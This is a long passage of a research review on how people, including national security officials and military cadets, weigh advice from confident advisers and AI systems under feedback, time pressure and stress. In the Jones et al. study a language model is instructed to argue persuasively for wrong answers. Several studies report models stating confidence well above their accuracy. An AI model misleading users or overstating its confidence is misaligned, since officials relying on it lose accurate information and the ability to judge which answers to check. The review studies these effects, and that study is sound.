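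Van Swol and Sniezek (2005) compared five possible reasons for following an expert: the judge's trust in the adviser, the adviser's confidence, the adviser's accuracy, whether the judge and adviser already knew each other, and whether the judge could set the adviser's pay. Trust and confidence both correlated with how often judges matched the advice. In a stepwise regression, which adds factors one at a time and keeps those that improve the prediction, only confidence was significant.

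Trust may still matter. If judges trust confident advisers more, the two factors overlap, and a stepwise regression may keep one and drop the other. The result also does not show that confidence caused the judges to follow the advice, because the researchers did not control how confident the advisers were.

### Preferring the overconfident adviser

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and thought he knew more. In the third experiment, his confidence also affected how many correct predictions they believed he had made.

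That last belief was mistaken. According to Sah and colleagues, the two advisers always predicted the same direction, and both were right about 18 of 24 stocks. The overconfident adviser just stated 15 percentage points more confidence, for example 80% where the other said 65%.

Sah and colleagues give reasons why the students may have missed the overconfidence. The students did not have to predict the stocks themselves, and apparently earned nothing for choosing the better adviser. A gap of 15 points may also have been too small to notice. On most trials the stock did what both advisers had predicted, so the one who had said 80% looked closer to the truth.

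Confidence is less persuasive once people see that an adviser has made an error. In both experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about the mistaken statement. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from later experiments that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match.

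### When judges can check the record

Sah and colleagues tested how much this evidence matters. In their second study, 377 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of five people from head-and-shoulders photographs. They then saw advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen full-body pictures, and could revise their guesses. The adviser named a ten-pound range and was either very confident (about 95% on average) or not (about 30%). Regardless of confidence, the adviser was either right or wrong all five times.

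One group learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been. A second group could buy this feedback in advance for one lottery ticket per photograph, and a third group never got any. The table shows the average weight of advice in each group.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.09 (p = 0.20) |
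| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.23 (p = 0.011) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.33 (p = 0.003) |

With free feedback, people mainly followed accuracy, giving accurate advisers a weight of 0.82 and inaccurate ones 0.53. Without feedback, accuracy made no difference (0.77 and 0.79), and people adopted a confident adviser's answer almost completely. The evidence that feedback reduces the influence of confidence is weaker than the table suggests. The gap between the first and last rows is 0.24, with a standard error of roughly 0.13 calculated from the published test statistics, so it falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

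People without feedback had a sensible reason to favor the more confident adviser. An adviser who gives a range only a 30% chance thinks the true weight is probably outside it, so if both advisers are honest, the one who says 95% deserves more trust. The participants' mistake was to assume that the advisers' confidence indicated accuracy, which they could not check without feedback.

Among participants who could buy feedback, only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought any, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident adviser. The price was high relative to the maximum of two tickets a participant could earn per photograph, so declining was not necessarily careless. But confidence seems to have discouraged people from checking their adviser, even though a confident adviser's errors would mislead them most. An official might likewise ask for a second opinion when an AI system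 reports a 60% chance of attack, but not when it reports 95%.

### Whether people dislike uncertain advice

People may judge an adviser less favourably for admitting uncertainty, depending on how the adviser expresses it. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) reported 11 studies in which 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events. Participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones. But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one event was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain.

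Gaertig and Simmons distinguish an adviser who seems unsure from advice that says an outcome is uncertain. An analyst who firmly states that the chance of an attack is 60% is giving uncertain advice with confidence. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception to people's acceptance of uncertain advice. They disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

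These studies measured how people rated and chose advisers, which may not predict how far people move towards the advice. In the two studies by Sah and colleagues, the correlations between an adviser's credibility rating and the weight people gave the advice were only 0.44 and 0.20. Someone might admire an analyst for saying 60% and still act more readily on the advice of a colleague who says 95%.

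### How people respond to language models

A language model's answer can express confidence through a number or through its wording, and a long, fluent answer may seem confident without either. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) separated some of these effects. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People could not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

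People who saw the model's ordinary explanations were generally too confident in its answers to multiple-choice questions, and they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time, compared with only 59–60% for people's confidence and 50% for guessing.

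In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their answers by saying they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and varied the length of the explanations. People had more confidence in answers with surer wording. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong, much as an adviser's unearned confidence would. References may have a similar effect, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations could increase trust even when they gave weak support.

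Wording that matches a model's internal confidence can also help people judge which of its answers are right, as Steyvers and colleagues found when they looked only at such cases. The participants' own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because most participants knew too little to find better ones. Learning that a system is unsure about an aircraft helps an official only if they can consult another source or have time to wait.

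Numerical confidence has similar effects. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people making loan decisions relied more on an AI's predictions when its confidence was high, including some that were wrong. They also tended to reject correct predictions when its confidence was low. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that users of an AI for breast cancer diagnosis agreed with it less and took longer when it showed low confidence. High confidence slightly increased their trust but slightly reduced their performance.

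An AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants reported more confidence in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest parallel to the feedback experiment by Sah and colleagues. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

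When people got feedback after each conversation, they later followed the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. In the first experiment, 37 students got feedback showing that their model had been wrong four times in a row, yet 61% of them followed it on the fifth question, probably because they felt unsure about that question.

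Jones and colleagues did not vary the model's stated confidence, so their results concern its record and its skill at arguing. Conversations were much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer, which suggests that fluent argument adds to a model's influence. People were also poor at recognising deliberate deception. The consistently wrong model had been instructed to mislead them, but those who encountered it thought it about equally likely that it was mistaken.

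### How well current models' confidence matches their accuracy

The best models now state their confidence about as well as a person does, at least on some questions, but others are badly overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

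Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score for someone who guesses at random and always says 25%. A well-calibrated model can also score worse than 0.1875, because the Brier score measures accuracy as well as calibration. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25. A well-calibrated model's expected score is no worse than that, so the 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shows serious miscalibration.

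Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on a task closer to an official's staff work. The models had to answer 41 questions by searching financial documents, and tried each question three times. In one condition they had only the relevant documents, and in the other these were mixed with many irrelevant ones. The table covers answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%.

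| Model | Documents | Answers | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Relevant only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 | Mixed | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Relevant only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Mixed | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

An official who took GPT-5.6-sol's confidence figure literally would expect about one error in 60 answers, but more than one in six were wrong. The model also stated at least 90% confidence in every answer it gave from the relevant documents alone, so its confidence was little help in deciding which answers to check. Fable 5's confidence was more informative. When it stated 80–89% confidence, it was right only about 65% of the time, so it was overconfident, but the lower figure still gave users a reason to be more careful with those answers.

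The test was small. Sánchez also found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers as wrong because of their wording, so the true gaps are probably somewhat smaller. Under the original grading, 72% of the six tested models' wrong answers from the mixed documents had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Provisional corrections lowered this to about 50%.

A model's confidence can be informative on one task and useless on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to accuracy or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Good calibration on financial documents is therefore weak evidence that a system's 95% confidence is reliable when it predicts whether a neighbouring country will invade.

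How developers train models may be part of the reason. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites work by Xie and colleagues, who found that training on example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence, while training that rewards the model's outputs tends to produce overconfidence. A model can therefore sound surer than it should without anyone intending to deceive, and the effect on an official is much the same as if it were bluffing. A technical fix may be possible. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain well-calibrated information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence does not reflect, and that adjusting the stated confidence to match it improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

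### Whether haste strengthens the pull of confidence

People can tell almost immediately whether an adviser sounds sure, but checking the adviser's record takes time. People in a hurry may therefore rely more on confidence, though no experiment appears to have tested this directly by varying both a deadline and the adviser's confidence.

The nearest evidence comes from distracted people. In an experiment described in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, participants heard two witnesses to an accident, each of whom was right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when she was right. Both then made further statements with confidence, and participants had to decide whom to believe. Adults who could concentrate chose the second witness, whose confidence had been a better guide. Adults doing a second task at the same time chose the witness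 who had always been confident, as five- and six-year-old children did. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, which reports the original research, likewise found that only adults used information about how well confidence had matched accuracy.

Distracted people and hurried people both have less attention for comparing an adviser's confidence with past accuracy. But a deadline differs from a second task, and someone with ten seconds and nothing else to do might still manage the comparison. In the study by Sah and colleagues, confidence influenced the group that had to give up lottery tickets to get feedback. This support is also indirect, because people may treat lost time differently from lost tickets.

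*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people often took it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed to justify certainty. If time pressure makes a reflective official think less carefully, that official might also start to take confidence as a sign of expertise. This is an inference, because the research compared different people and did not put the same people under pressure.

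Time pressure might also reduce the benefit of an adviser admitting uncertainty. In the breast cancer study, users took longer when the AI's confidence was low, and a deadline may not allow that extra time. But people still made some use of this information under a 25-second limit in the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, rejecting more of the AI's wrong predictions if they knew its confidence was low.

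Researchers could directly test whether time pressure strengthens the confidence heuristic by varying how confident advisers say they are, whether that confidence predicts their accuracy, and how much time people have to decide. If time pressure does strengthen the heuristic, people with less time should follow high-confidence advice more, even when an adviser's record shows that their confidence doesn't predict accuracy.

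Before a crisis, officials can check how often the answers a system gives with 95% confidence are right, provided the test questions resemble those they will face and the true answers are known. Few such cases exist for predicting a war, so even an official with plenty of time may be in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback, with only the system's confidence to go by.

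## How officials and officers treat advice from AI

The argument that a crisis could make officials depend on AI is based on the assumption that they discount its advice at other times. Most experiments on advice can't test that assumption, because their subjects are students and online workers. The few experiments on people in government or the armed forces partly support it, but also suggest that officials readily accept some AI advice, especially when it matches their own views.

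Military crews have both rejected correct information from automated systems and relied on incorrect information. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, two accidents involving the Patriot missile system killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to an error by an automated aid and partly to a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Such cases cannot show which mistake is more common.

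### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of human judgment, even when there is good evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person. Someone can show algorithm appreciation and still give an algorithm's advice too little weight. For example, an official who gives a colleague's estimate a weight of 0.25 and an AI system's estimate a weight of 0.40 favours the system, but still underweights its estimate if the right weight is 0.70.

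In a well-known experiment on aversion, published by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, people who saw an algorithm make a mistake lost more trust in it than people lost in a human who made the same mistake, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024).

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm. In one experiment, 154 people from a university's participant pool estimated a man's weight from a photograph. They gave advice a weight of 0.50 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.35 when it was labelled as coming from another participant. When other people could choose their adviser, 75% chose the algorithm.

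People are less likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues asked 403 people, before they had made an estimate, to choose whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be an ordinary preference for one's own answer.

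The two sets of results are also compatible because they concern different moments. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 experiments either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent until they saw it perform. An official might likewise start out favoring a new AI system and turn against it after a few false alarms.

Repeated errors do not always have this effect. Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a moving display, then revise their estimates after seeing a machine's. Participants learned the true answer after every trial, so they could compare the machine's accuracy with their own. The most common response was still a simple average of the two estimates, however far apart they were.

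The city-management experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri compared AI and human advisers directly, but the ranking of the advisers depends on how the weight given to their advice is calculated. When they fitted one weight to all participants' forecasts together, the organisation's AI got 0.65, and the personal AI assistant and the human expert each got 0.55. When they averaged each participant's weight of advice instead, the order reversed, with 0.38 for the organisation's AI, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the expert. The first method gives more influence to forecasts where the participant and the adviser disagreed widely. The confidence intervals of the fitted weights overlap heavily, and each adviser came with different forecasting tasks, so the experiment does not clearly show a preference for AI or human advice.

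The experiment does show that people often go without advice that takes effort to get. In some rounds, participants saw the personal assistant's recommendation only if they typed a code before a time limit. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and the limit was ten seconds, but in only 20% (27 of 138) when the code had ten characters and the limit was eight seconds. They tried in only 58 of those 138 harder rounds. The tasks also changed from round to round, so the code may not explain the whole drop. But 20 of the 69 participants did not obtain the advice in any of the ten rounds that required a code. An official may similarly never consult a system that takes several steps to open, even if they think it is accurate.

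### National security professionals

The most direct evidence that officials discount AI advice comes from the last experiment by Logg and colleagues. They recruited 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors, and 301 online workers. Everyone estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and made three forecasts about 2016 and 2017, then revised each answer after seeing advice. Everyone received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

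The online workers gave more weight to the advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals heavily discounted both kinds, giving each a weight below the roughly 0.30 that Logg and colleagues consider typical of such experiments. So the professionals were reluctant to use anyone's advice and showed no particular dislike of algorithms.

The results seem to support Logg and colleagues' conclusion that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring the algorithm. The professionals forecast about as well as the online workers when the advice was labelled as human, but less well when it was labelled as an algorithm's (p = 0.042 for the difference in pattern).

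That conclusion is based on the three forecasts in the table. The scores are Brier scores, which range from 0 to 2. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.50.

| Question | Advice | What happened | Score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| Would a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
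| Would the United Kingdom formally begin to leave the EU before July 2017? | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The advice averaged 0.68, which is worse than answering 50% every time. This may have been bad luck, since the sanctions came two days before the deadline. But because the advice did so badly, the experiment is weak evidence that people should have followed it more. If the experiment had used three other events, the professionals' caution might have helped them.

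The two groups differed in sex and age as well as expertise. All but three of the professionals were men, compared with about half of the online workers, and the professionals were older on average. Heavy discounting also may not have been a mistake for the professionals, because people who know more about a subject have better grounds for trusting their own answers, as Yaniv's history students did. The experiment dates from 2016 and showed participants only a number and a label, so an official today might respond differently to a language model that can argue for its forecast.

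### Whether power makes people listen less

Senior officials, unlike most participants, have power over other people. *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reports four experiments in which feeling powerful made people use less advice. In the first, 107 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or their last visit to a supermarket. They then guessed people's weights from photographs with advice to help them, and those who felt more powerful used the advice less.

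In the later experiments, people who felt powerful discounted experts as heavily as novices, while everyone else gave experts more weight. Tost and colleagues argue that an expert's knowledge threatens a powerful person's standing, so the powerful person becomes more confident and tries to outdo the expert. When the experimenters made powerful participants feel cooperative towards their advisers, those participants gave experts more weight than novices.

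These results need the same caution as Gino and Moore's paper on difficult tasks, because Gino is one of the three authors. Anyone relying on the experiments should first establish who collected and kept the data for each one. Other researchers offer some support. Tost and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by See, Morrison, Rothman and Soll as evidence that power makes judgments less accurate by making people less open to others' views. The professionals who discounted all advice in the experiment by Logg and colleagues fit the same pattern, but that study did not measure how powerful they felt.

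Even if the effect is real, it may not extend to machines. A minister who resents being corrected by a general may not mind being corrected by software, which cannot take their job or tell colleagues who was right. But an analyst who expects AI to replace her has a reason to compete with it. Writing about a memory of power for a few minutes is also very different from holding office for years, when an official may learn to rely on staff.

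### Following the system when it agrees

Officials may not treat all of an AI system's advice alike. In *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), Dutch police officers received recommendations from a mock AI system. They trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations did not make them trust the recommendations more.

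According to Selten and colleagues, officers who judge for themselves can catch a faulty recommendation, but they will also reject a sound one that would have corrected their own bias. An official who already believes that a neighbouring country is about to attack might immediately accept an AI system's warning of an attack but dismiss its assessment that no attack is coming.

Selective use also makes it hard to interpret how often officials follow AI. Suppose an officer and a system independently reach the same conclusion in 70 of 100 cases, and the officer keeps her own view in the other 30. Her record shows that she followed the system 70% of the time, although it never changed a decision. An auditor who saw only that figure might worry that she depended on the system, when the real problem was that she never learned anything from it.

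If an official and an AI system worked from the same radar track, the system's agreement adds little evidence. Agreement can still make officials more confident, as it did for the students in the capital-cities experiment.

Interviews with officials also suggest that they exercise independent judgment. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed "street-level" officials, who apply public policy to individual cases, about the algorithmic tools they use at work. Most often they combined the tool's output with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. However, interviews depend on what people notice and are willing to admit. An official who had come to accept every recommendation might sincerely report combining the tool's output with their own judgment.

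### Experience with AI

Experience with AI could make people more willing to use its advice or better at seeing its faults. Horowitz and Kahn tested this with about 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. They then identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then suggested an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

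Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI based on their knowledge, familiarity and experience using it. In the fitted results, people with the least background switched their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

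The rise and fall do not show that moderately experienced people overrelied on the AI. Switching counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so the 25% group may have used more advice of both kinds. Few participants were also near the top of the range. About three-quarters scored below 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

People switched about 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds changed both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the difference could be due to haste, a poor view, or both.

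How often people switched also depended on how the experimenters described the adviser. When they said it had "undergone extensive testing and training", people switched most often on the human analyst's advice, but when they said it was still being tested, people switched more often on the AI's. The public seems to mind a lack of testing less in an AI than in a person.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

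Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25. This is the closest available test of how future officers use AI advice when they have little time. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

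| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Kept first answer when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when it was given | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the best measure of overreliance, because it leaves out the rounds in which the advice was right. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and accuracy in practice rounds. By this measure, cadets overrelied on the AI less than half as often as the public.

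The third row seems to include people who already agreed with the system and so had no advice to reject. Kahn and colleagues treat the whole row as algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets rejected right advice as often as the public did. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds with advice. The table has 516, so it must include nearly all of them, whether or not the cadet already agreed with the system.

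A rough calculation suggests that the cadets used the AI quite well. Its advice was right in about half of the rounds, or 258. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. If their first answers here were as accurate, they disagreed with right advice about 59 times and switched to it about 29 times (half), and they disagreed with wrong advice about 199 times and switched to it 20 times (a tenth). The share who switched to right advice would be below half if the time limit made their first answers worse. But if cadets could tell good advice from bad this well, distrust of machines alone would not explain their behavior.

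The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. The cadets were less likely than the public to think AI is more accurate than people and more likely to worry about its dangers, but a larger share of them found it exciting.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. The public had identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, about the same as guessing, so many of them had little basis for resisting wrong advice. The statistical model adjusts for this, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The public also took part in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people, while the cadets took part in 2025.

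The cadets were not yet officers, and mistakes in the experiment had no consequences for them. They also judged each aircraft before seeing the advice, a protection that an operator would lose if the screen showed the system's identification from the start.

### Four seconds to decide on a drone strike

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, came closer to the conditions of a crisis by giving participants a grave decision as well as a deadline. Their 36 participants, cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, played drone pilots deciding whether to attack groups of enemies. They had 4 or 15 seconds to decide, and an AI system gave them a recommendation in only some trials.

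An attack was clearly justified in some trials and clearly unjustified in others. Other trials were moral dilemmas, in which an attack would remove a threat to allied troops but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure. Participants attacked in 96% of the justified cases, 2% of the unjustified ones and 60% of the dilemmas. After seeing the outcome of each decision, they rated how responsible they felt for it on a scale from −100 to 100.

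AI advice lowered the average rating from 75 to 69, and the shorter deadline lowered it from 73 to 71. Both changes were statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale. The shorter deadline had a larger effect in the dilemmas, where the average fell from 74 to 70.

Salatino and colleagues expected haste to make participants rely more on the AI, but they report no measure of how often participants agreed with it. They found no effect of the AI or the deadline on how often participants attacked, but participants may still have followed the AI's advice. If it recommended an attack in half of the dilemmas, someone who followed every recommendation could attack about as often as someone who followed none.

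The fall in responsibility is therefore only indirect evidence about reliance. Officers may feel less responsible because they let the system decide, or because they made up their own minds but can still share the blame with the system. With four seconds to choose, they may also reasonably feel they had less control over the result. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to record the recommendation in each trial and compare it with a judgment the officer made without it.

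### Advice and authority

Officials might accept an AI adviser and still object to a system that makes decisions itself. Christopher Whyte, who studies homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. According to the school's summary, some participants had no AI, some had it as an aid and some faced a crisis in which AI had authority to make decisions.

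The professionals hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge, but behaved much as people usually do in a crisis when it was only an aid. Their behavior with the aid doesn't show how much weight they gave its advice, because someone who accepts every recommendation could look just as calm as someone who checks each one.

Another of Whyte's studies, *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (2025), examined how professionals respond to different kinds of AI in a crisis. The AI in this study was part of the threat, though people sometimes cite the study as evidence about AI advice. According to a press release from the VCU Wilder School, the professionals faced a foreign government's interference in an election. The attackers were human hackers, hackers with some help from AI, or a "strategic" AI program that directed the whole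 operation.

Professionals who faced the strategic AI hesitated more, doubted their training and asked for more intelligence. But a small group who believed that AI could fully replace their profession took risks and acted rashly, against their training. Whyte calls this the "Great Machine" problem, in which belief in the overwhelming power of one technology leads people to overlook how it works.

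Someone who overestimates an enemy's AI might respond quite differently to their own side's system, so the same group would not necessarily defer to an AI adviser. The abstract describes the sample as national security decision-makers from across the United States, while the press release describes it as almost 700 professionals from the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia. The abstract may cover only part of the data, so the figure of almost 700 may not apply to the published results.

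### What practitioners say about AI

National security practitioners want AI to help with decisions but worry about its speed. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organisation. Most had worked in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They ranked AI speeding up decisions beyond human command as the top military risk, and named decision support and cyber defence among the largest military opportunities.

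Ninety-six percent of them said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% agreed that AI should not control nuclear command systems autonomously. A smaller majority, 56%, favoured a ban on lethal autonomous action without human authorisation.

A president who adopts an AI system's assessment without any judgment of their own has still formally made the decision, so a rule that a human must decide does not determine how much the human relies on AI. In the foreword, retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that AI is entering the sensing, warning and decision-support parts of nuclear command even as policy keeps it away from launch decisions. Some respondents seem to worry about a gradual loss of judgment. When asked to rank the threats from advanced AI, 39% put humans gradually ceding agency to AI among their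 top concerns.

The survey records opinions, and people who say they would keep control may not do so under pressure. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Officials who have given AI less thought may be more trusting or more dismissive. All respondents were based in the United States, so the results are also weak evidence of how officials elsewhere would treat the same advice.

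### When the AI is more accurate than the official

Officials lose more accuracy by discounting AI advice as AI systems improve. In the earlier example of the military column, where the system's errors were half the size of the official's, a weight of 0.30 leaves a typical error of 14.3 vehicles, compared with 8.9 at the best weight. The professionals whom Logg and colleagues studied gave advice even less weight. An official may have a good reason to doubt a particular forecast, such as secret intelligence that the system lacks. But an official who discounts every adviser by habit will also discount forecasts that there is no good reason to doubt.

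## How stress, fatigue and threat change openness to advice

As well as working to a deadline, officials in a crisis may be frightened, short of sleep and aware that a mistake could kill people. Researchers disagree about how this strain affects leaders' openness to advice. Some argue that leaders listen less because a threat narrows their attention and concentrates authority in their hands, while others argue that leaders listen more because they become less sure of themselves.

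### Two accounts of leaders under threat

In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Staw, Sandelands and Dutton made the best-known case for the first view. They argued from a review of earlier research that a serious threat makes individuals, groups and organisations take in less information and fall back on familiar responses, while control passes to fewer people higher up. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2025), DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues called for research to clarify which threats produce this rigidity and under what conditions.

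George (1986) reports in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* that Holsti found similar behaviour in records from the weeks before the First World War. As stress grew, European leaders exchanged far more messages but often disregarded information that did not fit their expectations. They also saw few choices for themselves and many for their opponents. However, armies were mobilising then, so the leaders may have been right that they were running out of options.

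George also cites detailed studies of later crises in which the quality of decisions often stayed the same or improved. He says that moderate stress generally improves performance and severe stress harms it. But the turning point varies with the person, the task and the group, so this pattern is of little use for prediction, even though it can fit almost any outcome afterwards.

The second view has some support from studies of small groups, which Driskell and Salas (1991) review in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*. In a 1955 study by Lanzetta, four-person groups under stress asked for opinions more and competed less for leadership. Torrance observed that under stress, members of military teams deferred more to their leaders, but the leaders also felt more need to seek others' judgments.

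Under both views, subordinates defer more under stress. This can be dangerous. In a simulator study, airline captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over. The views differ on whether the person in charge also becomes more open to others.

### Navy students expecting tear gas

Driskell and Salas tested this with 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student met a partner over closed-circuit television and believed they would work as a team, but the partner was a recording. Some students met a Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and others met a Seaman Webster, whom they outranked.

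To create stress, the researchers told some of the students that a small amount of tear gas would enter the room during the task, much as in a training exercise that Navy students knew and disliked. The room had warning signs and exhaust vents, but the researchers released no gas. They also told these students that only their own final answers would count as the team's score.

Each student saw 25 slides, each with two checkerboard patterns. For each slide, the student judged which pattern had more white, saw the partner's choice and then gave a final answer. The patterns were so evenly balanced that the students had no real basis for choosing, and the partner usually disagreed. The table shows how often students switched to the partner's answer after a disagreement.

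| Student's rank | No stress | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Below the partner's | 43.0% | 58.9% |
| Above the partner's | 26.7% | 40.5% |

Stress made students switch more often whether or not they outranked their partner. Switching rose by 16 percentage points among lower-ranking students and 14 among higher-ranking ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.79). If authority had become more centralised, the higher-ranking students should have switched less.

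Random answering is unlikely to explain this. Students too worried about the gas to concentrate might have answered at random, but they would then have switched half the time, and the lower-ranking students switched more often than that. Random answers could account for the increase among the higher-ranking students only if about six in ten of their final answers were random.

It is less clear which part of the stress mattered. The students who expected gas were also solely responsible for the team's score, so they may have followed their partner to share the blame for a bad result. Since the slides had no clear right answer, the experiment can't show whether listening more was wise. The higher-ranking students also outranked only one seaman and were not experienced leaders.

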